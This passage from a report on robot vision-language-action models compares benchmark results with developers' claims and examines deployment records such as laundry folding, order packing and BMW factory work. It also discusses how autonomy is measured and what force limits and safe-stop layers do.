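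In the open track, operators made up tasks on the spot and compared two models on each, with the models' identities hidden and neither trained for the task. The VLAs had already been trained on a dataset for the robot. After 5,699 comparisons, no system had a success rate above 13 per cent in any of six kinds of task, which ranged from picking and placing to using tools. Attempts succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent of the time on those rated 9 or 10.

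MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score among the VLAs in all six categories. Several RoboColosseum researchers also built MolmoAct2, so the blinding matters here too.

General models did at least as well as the VLAs. In 901 comparisons, the general model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and they tied in 242. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led their VLA opponents by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar result, with general language models in the first two places of its index of robot benchmarks. Playground invites developers to have their models evaluated, so it has an interest in the index. Training a network to output motor commands no longer guarantees an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, although general models can still be far too slow for work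 that needs quick reactions.

The fine-tuning track measures how well a VLA learns a task. Each model trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, which operators had recorded on the same robot in the same place, and then made 25 attempts. The table gives average success rates over five tasks per robot.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
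| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

GR00T's lead on the SO-101 is about six attempts in 125 and could be chance. π0.5's leads on the other two arms are much larger. On the YAM arms, operators stopped one of GR00T's tasks for safety after nine attempts, and the remaining 16 were counted as failures in its score. On the humanoid, no model completed any task, though average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent.

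How well a model performed without extra training was a poor guide to how well it performed after fine-tuning. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the open track but first after fine-tuning. The overall correlations between the two rankings mean little with only five models, and the tasks and starting weights also differed. But someone using the open ranking to choose a model to fine-tune for a factory job would have passed over the one that ranked first after fine-tuning.

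The open ranking is also less stable than you would expect from the number of comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 85 per cent of pairs for the Franka and the YAM arms, but only 59 per cent for the SO-101, where chance would give 50 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent agreement with the final ranking took about 1,000 comparisons when pairs were chosen at random, and 400 to 500 when the most informative pairs were chosen.

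### How developers' results hold up

When outsiders have repeated a developer's comparison, they have mostly found the same ranking. π0.5 beat π0 in both RoboChallenge settings. NVIDIA had found DreamZero better than π0.5 on a Franka arm. In June, DreamZero also ranked above every Physical Intelligence model in RoboArena, although NVIDIA helped to develop that benchmark.

Rankings of different companies' models depend much more on the test. In August 2026, G0.5 led the simulated RoboDojo benchmark with a success rate of 14.9 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for π0.5, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). Two months later, π0.5 made more progress than G0.5 on all four robots in RoboColosseum's fine-tuning track.

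Success rates carry over to independent tests less reliably than rankings do. Physical Intelligence reports 60 to 80 per cent for π0.7 on unseen tasks, while no system in RoboColosseum's open track exceeded 13 per cent in any category. Both figures can be accurate, because π0.7 did not take part and the tasks were different. A developer picks tasks it expects to show what its model can do, whereas RoboColosseum's operators picked tasks that seemed feasible with the objects around them. A buyer's own tasks could resemble either set.

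π0.7 and the Gemini Robotics models have the most impressive results reported by developers, but none of them appears in RoboColosseum, in the RoboChallenge results above or among RoboArena's three leaders in June. Google and Physical Intelligence could enter RoboArena and RoboChallenge without sharing their models' weights, because both let developers run a model on their own computers. Outsiders cannot enter a closed model on a company's behalf. Physical Intelligence's new API may change that, but testers could not say which version they had measured unless the company named the model behind it.

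Developers can fairly reply that a low score in an outside test may reflect an unfamiliar camera, robot or controller as well as the model. The LIBERO-Plus results with moved cameras illustrate this. Yakefu and colleagues let entrants run their own models partly because it is difficult to get somebody else's model to work correctly on different computers. They also wanted to support methods such as real-time chunking, which need precise control over when the robot receives each command.

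This reply is more convincing about success rates than about rankings, because both models in a pair use the same camera and controller. A model can still have an advantage if its training data came from a similar set-up. RoboColosseum reduced the problem by fixing the cameras and controls for each type of robot and training every VLA on data from that type, but success rates were still very low. π0.5's 84 per cent on the Franka after fine-tuning shows that the hardware and controller worked, but those tasks were different and came with demonstrations. To separate the two explanations, testers could give each model demonstrations of unrelated tasks on the test robot, then measure how much it improves on the original tasks.

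## Records from robots at work

A warehouse robot repeats one job thousands of times, at a site prepared for it and using a model trained on that job. A deployment therefore resembles RoboColosseum's fine-tuning track much more than its open track, and the deployment's record is mainly evidence of reliability. Few companies publish such records, and some that do don't say whether a VLA controls the robot.

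### Folding laundry and packing orders

The clearest records of VLAs in paid work are two companies' own accounts of using Physical Intelligence's models, which Physical Intelligence (2026) published on 24 February. Weave Robotics' robot folds customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses across the United States. Both companies run copies of π0.6 fine-tuned for the job by imitation, without the practice that produced π∗0.6. Remote staff take over when a robot has trouble.

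RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports 92 per cent autonomy for the laundry robot and 165 items packed an hour for Ultra's robot, attributing both figures to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. The company's own post charts both measures but does not give either number. It does give a figure of 96.4 per cent autonomy for an Ultra robot filmed without a break for a full shift.

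These records also help to compare versions, because the customers changed the model while the job stayed the same. Ultra reports a clear improvement from π0 to π0.5 and again to π0.6, and Weave found that π0.6 worked by itself for a larger share of the time than π0.5. Some of the gain may come from extra data, since neither company reports whether the older and newer versions trained on the same recordings from its sites. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to π0.6's pretraining as well as its fine-tuning, the robot needed half as many interventions per load and had 42 per cent fewer episodes in which it missed a grasp at least twice in a row.

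Phillip Sharrette of Tumble, the laundry service that uses the laundry robot Isaac, told KION that it was a bit slow, at about two minutes per item. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Clothes-folding robot joins San Francisco laundry service, boosting business and curiosity* (2025), Tumble's chief executive said that Isaac was already saving labour and could eventually lower the price of a bag from $55 to about $35. The robot also brought more business to its shop, though novelty may explain part of that, because passers-by kept stopping to photograph it. These interviews date from December 2025, so they may describe an earlier model than the one in the February figures.

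Weave now sells a home version for about $8,000. The robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load, and New Atlas reports that a remote operator sometimes helps with tricky garments. According to eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, it also gets weekly software updates. A year of records from one robot could therefore cover about 50 slightly different versions of the system.

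### What "autonomous" counts

Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so 92 per cent autonomy in an eight-hour shift means about 38 minutes of human intervention. Other measures can give quite different results for the same shift.

Suppose a robot folds 240 garments in eight hours. It starts 300 folds because it abandons 60 bad ones and starts over without help. A remote operator steps in once on each of 30 garments, for an average of 77 seconds.

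| What counts | Calculation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without remote help | 441.5 ÷ 480 | 92% |
| Garments finished without remote help | 210 ÷ 240 | 88% |
| Attempts without remote help | 270 ÷ 300 | 90% |
| Whole shifts without remote help | 0 ÷ 1 | 0% |

The abandoned folds raise the score for attempts even though they produced nothing. None of these measures counts the work of people on site, such as loading the robot and taking away the folded clothes.

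Physical Intelligence does not say what Ultra's 96.4 per cent measures. If it is a share of time, a person helped for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, and the robot packed 165 an hour, it needed help with about 48 of the 1,320 items it packed in a shift, or one every ten minutes.

A difference of a few percentage points in how often robots need help matters a great deal to a company that wants one operator to look after many of them. Suppose one operator looks after ten robots, and each needs help 8 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need help at once about 19 per cent of the time, so at least one will have to wait. If each robot needs help 3.6 per cent of the time, that happens about 5 per cent of the time.

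### Factories and a parcel livestream

Three other records from 2025 and 2026 include numbers. In the first, a humanoid called Figure 02 loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group and the robot's maker, Figure, have both described that work, Figure in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. In the second, Figure broadcast its newer Figure 03 robots sorting parcels in May 2026, and Noqta (2026) reports the totals. The third is a test by Siemens (2026) at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, where a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved totes (storage containers).

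| Robot and job | Length of record | Throughput | Human help | VLA? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weave, folding laundry | Not published | About 30 items an hour | 8% of the time | Yes | RoboHorizon, KION |
| Ultra, packing orders | One full shift on video | 165 items an hour | 3.6%, undefined | Yes | Physical Intelligence, RoboHorizon |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | About 1,250 hours | About 72 parts an hour | Not published | Not stated | BMW Group, Figure |
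| Figure 03, sorting parcels | 200 hours | About 1,250 an hour | None, according to Figure | Yes | Noqta |
| Humanoid's HMND 01, moving totes | Two weeks on site | 60 totes an hour | Not published | Not stated | Siemens |

BMW reports 1,250 hours of work over ten months. At ten hours a day, five days a week, the schedule BMW gives, that would fill only 25 weeks, while ten full months would come to over 2,000 hours. Figure mentions six months of daily running, which fits the lower total, so the rest of the period probably went on setup and testing.

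The robot's average pace was also well below its target. Figure required it to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, or about 129 an hour, but it loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or 72 an hour. Waiting for the production line, stoppages or slow loading could explain the gap. Figure also aimed to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to have no interventions in a shift, the strictest measure in the earlier table, but it did not publish the results for these targets.

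Figure 03 began a harder job at the same plant in June 2026. It takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order that the assembly line needs them, as Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. This time a VLA controls the robot. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* reports that Helix 02, a successor to the two-level Helix, moves the hands, arms, torso and feet together. But Figure calls the work a first demonstration and gives no hours, speeds or intervention counts. BMW's head of logistics at the plant told the New York Times in August that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

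The parcel livestream has the highest throughput in the table, but it was a company demonstration rather than paid work. Three robots took turns at a conveyor belt, picking up each parcel and putting it down with its barcode facing the right way. They handled about 249,560 parcels in 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds. TechRadar reports that Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, considers about three seconds per parcel human speed.

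Adcock described the first 24 hours as "continuous autonomous operation without failure", according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. But a critic quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* noticed parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. By "failure", Adcock must therefore have meant something like a halt rather than a badly sorted parcel. Some people also doubted that the robots were fully autonomous, and a video stream cannot show whether they were.

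Siemens reports that its test robot met every target, including more than eight hours of uptime. Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026) gives the robot's continuous autonomous running time as "more than 30 minutes". The two figures are compatible, because uptime usually means the time a machine is available for work. The success rate was above 90 per cent. At 60 attempts an hour, a rate of exactly 90 per cent would mean six failures an hour, each of which a person or a machine would have to handle.

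### What weeks of repetition reveal

If a packing robot had a fault that spoiled one order in 1,000, the fault would not appear in about 95 per cent of trials of 50 attempts, which is a large trial by the standards of robot research. In a robot packing 165 items an hour, the fault would occur about once every six hours. Ultra's staff see such cases regularly and report that π0.6 recovers from unusual situations more intelligently than earlier models and chooses from a wider range of strategies. Each human correction becomes training data for the next version.

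Long use also wears out hardware. At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part, because it had to fit three joints, their electronics and cabling into a small space that got hot. For Figure 03, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Such breakdowns stop production just as a bad grasp does, and a better VLA would not have prevented them.

Results from deployments can look far better than results elsewhere, partly because companies choose or arrange the work to suit the robots. BMW deliberately started in its body shop, which was already highly automated and had staff used to new machines. Ultra splits its customers' work into smaller steps that the model can follow. Figure's robots handled a small part of what a parcel centre does. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots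 completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure measured 9 per cent for a model trained without its dataset of human behaviour.

The companies also decide which results to publish. Physical Intelligence presented encouraging results from two partners, and a customer who gives up on a robot has little reason to announce it. It would be stronger evidence if a paying customer expanded its use of the robots. The logistics company GXO has agreed to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

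These deployments are still small beside those of specialised machines. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robots, designed to unload trailers and containers, have handled 50 million boxes. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) gives the fleet's current pace as about 800,000 a week. One Ultra robot packing 165 items an hour would handle 6,600 in a 40-hour week. Packing varied orders into soft packaging is a different job from unloading boxes, and Ultra argues that traditional automation was too rigid for it. Carscoops reports that Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that, for more repetitive factory work, a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

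### Controllers, force limits and safe stops

Imitation learning does not guarantee that an arm will stay below a given force or out of a given space, and nobody can test a VLA on every image it might receive. Engineers can directly test a fixed limit on speed or force.

A small error shows why such limits matter. Many VLAs output positions, and a separate controller works out how hard the motors must push to reach them. Suppose the model misjudges the height of a table and sends the gripper to a point 3 cm below the surface. If the controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the gripper presses on the table with

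F = 1,000 × 0.03 = 30 newtons,

roughly the weight of a 3 kg object. With a limit of 20 newtons, the controller stops increasing the force before then, even though the VLA's command has not changed.

The controller can also react between the VLA's outputs. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 5 cm in the time π0 takes to compute a chunk, about 100 milliseconds. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), citing Sacra, describes a separate software layer that turns the output of Physical Intelligence's model into joint commands within limits on force and speed.

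In its model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, Google DeepMind recommends three kinds of protection around the VLA:

- A reasoning model judges whether an action makes sense. A force limit would not stop a robot from gently pouring bleach into a cup.
- Low-level controllers plan movements that avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and limit its force.
- Safety mechanisms specific to the hardware provide protection that does not depend on the VLA. An emergency stop is a familiar example.

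The company also tested the model on specific robots for collisions, quality of movement and behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Those tests cannot cover every workplace, so the model card describes the outer layers as necessary.

Google's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can safely stop a robot when somebody comes too close, according to Parada. Google also tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and requests human help when it is uncertain. But the model is a neural network that can misread a scene, so it cannot replace the simpler layers beneath it.

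Stopping safely is also harder for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to a table, which can usually hold still. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs may fall on the person it stopped to avoid, so its balance controller has to keep working after the VLA has stopped.
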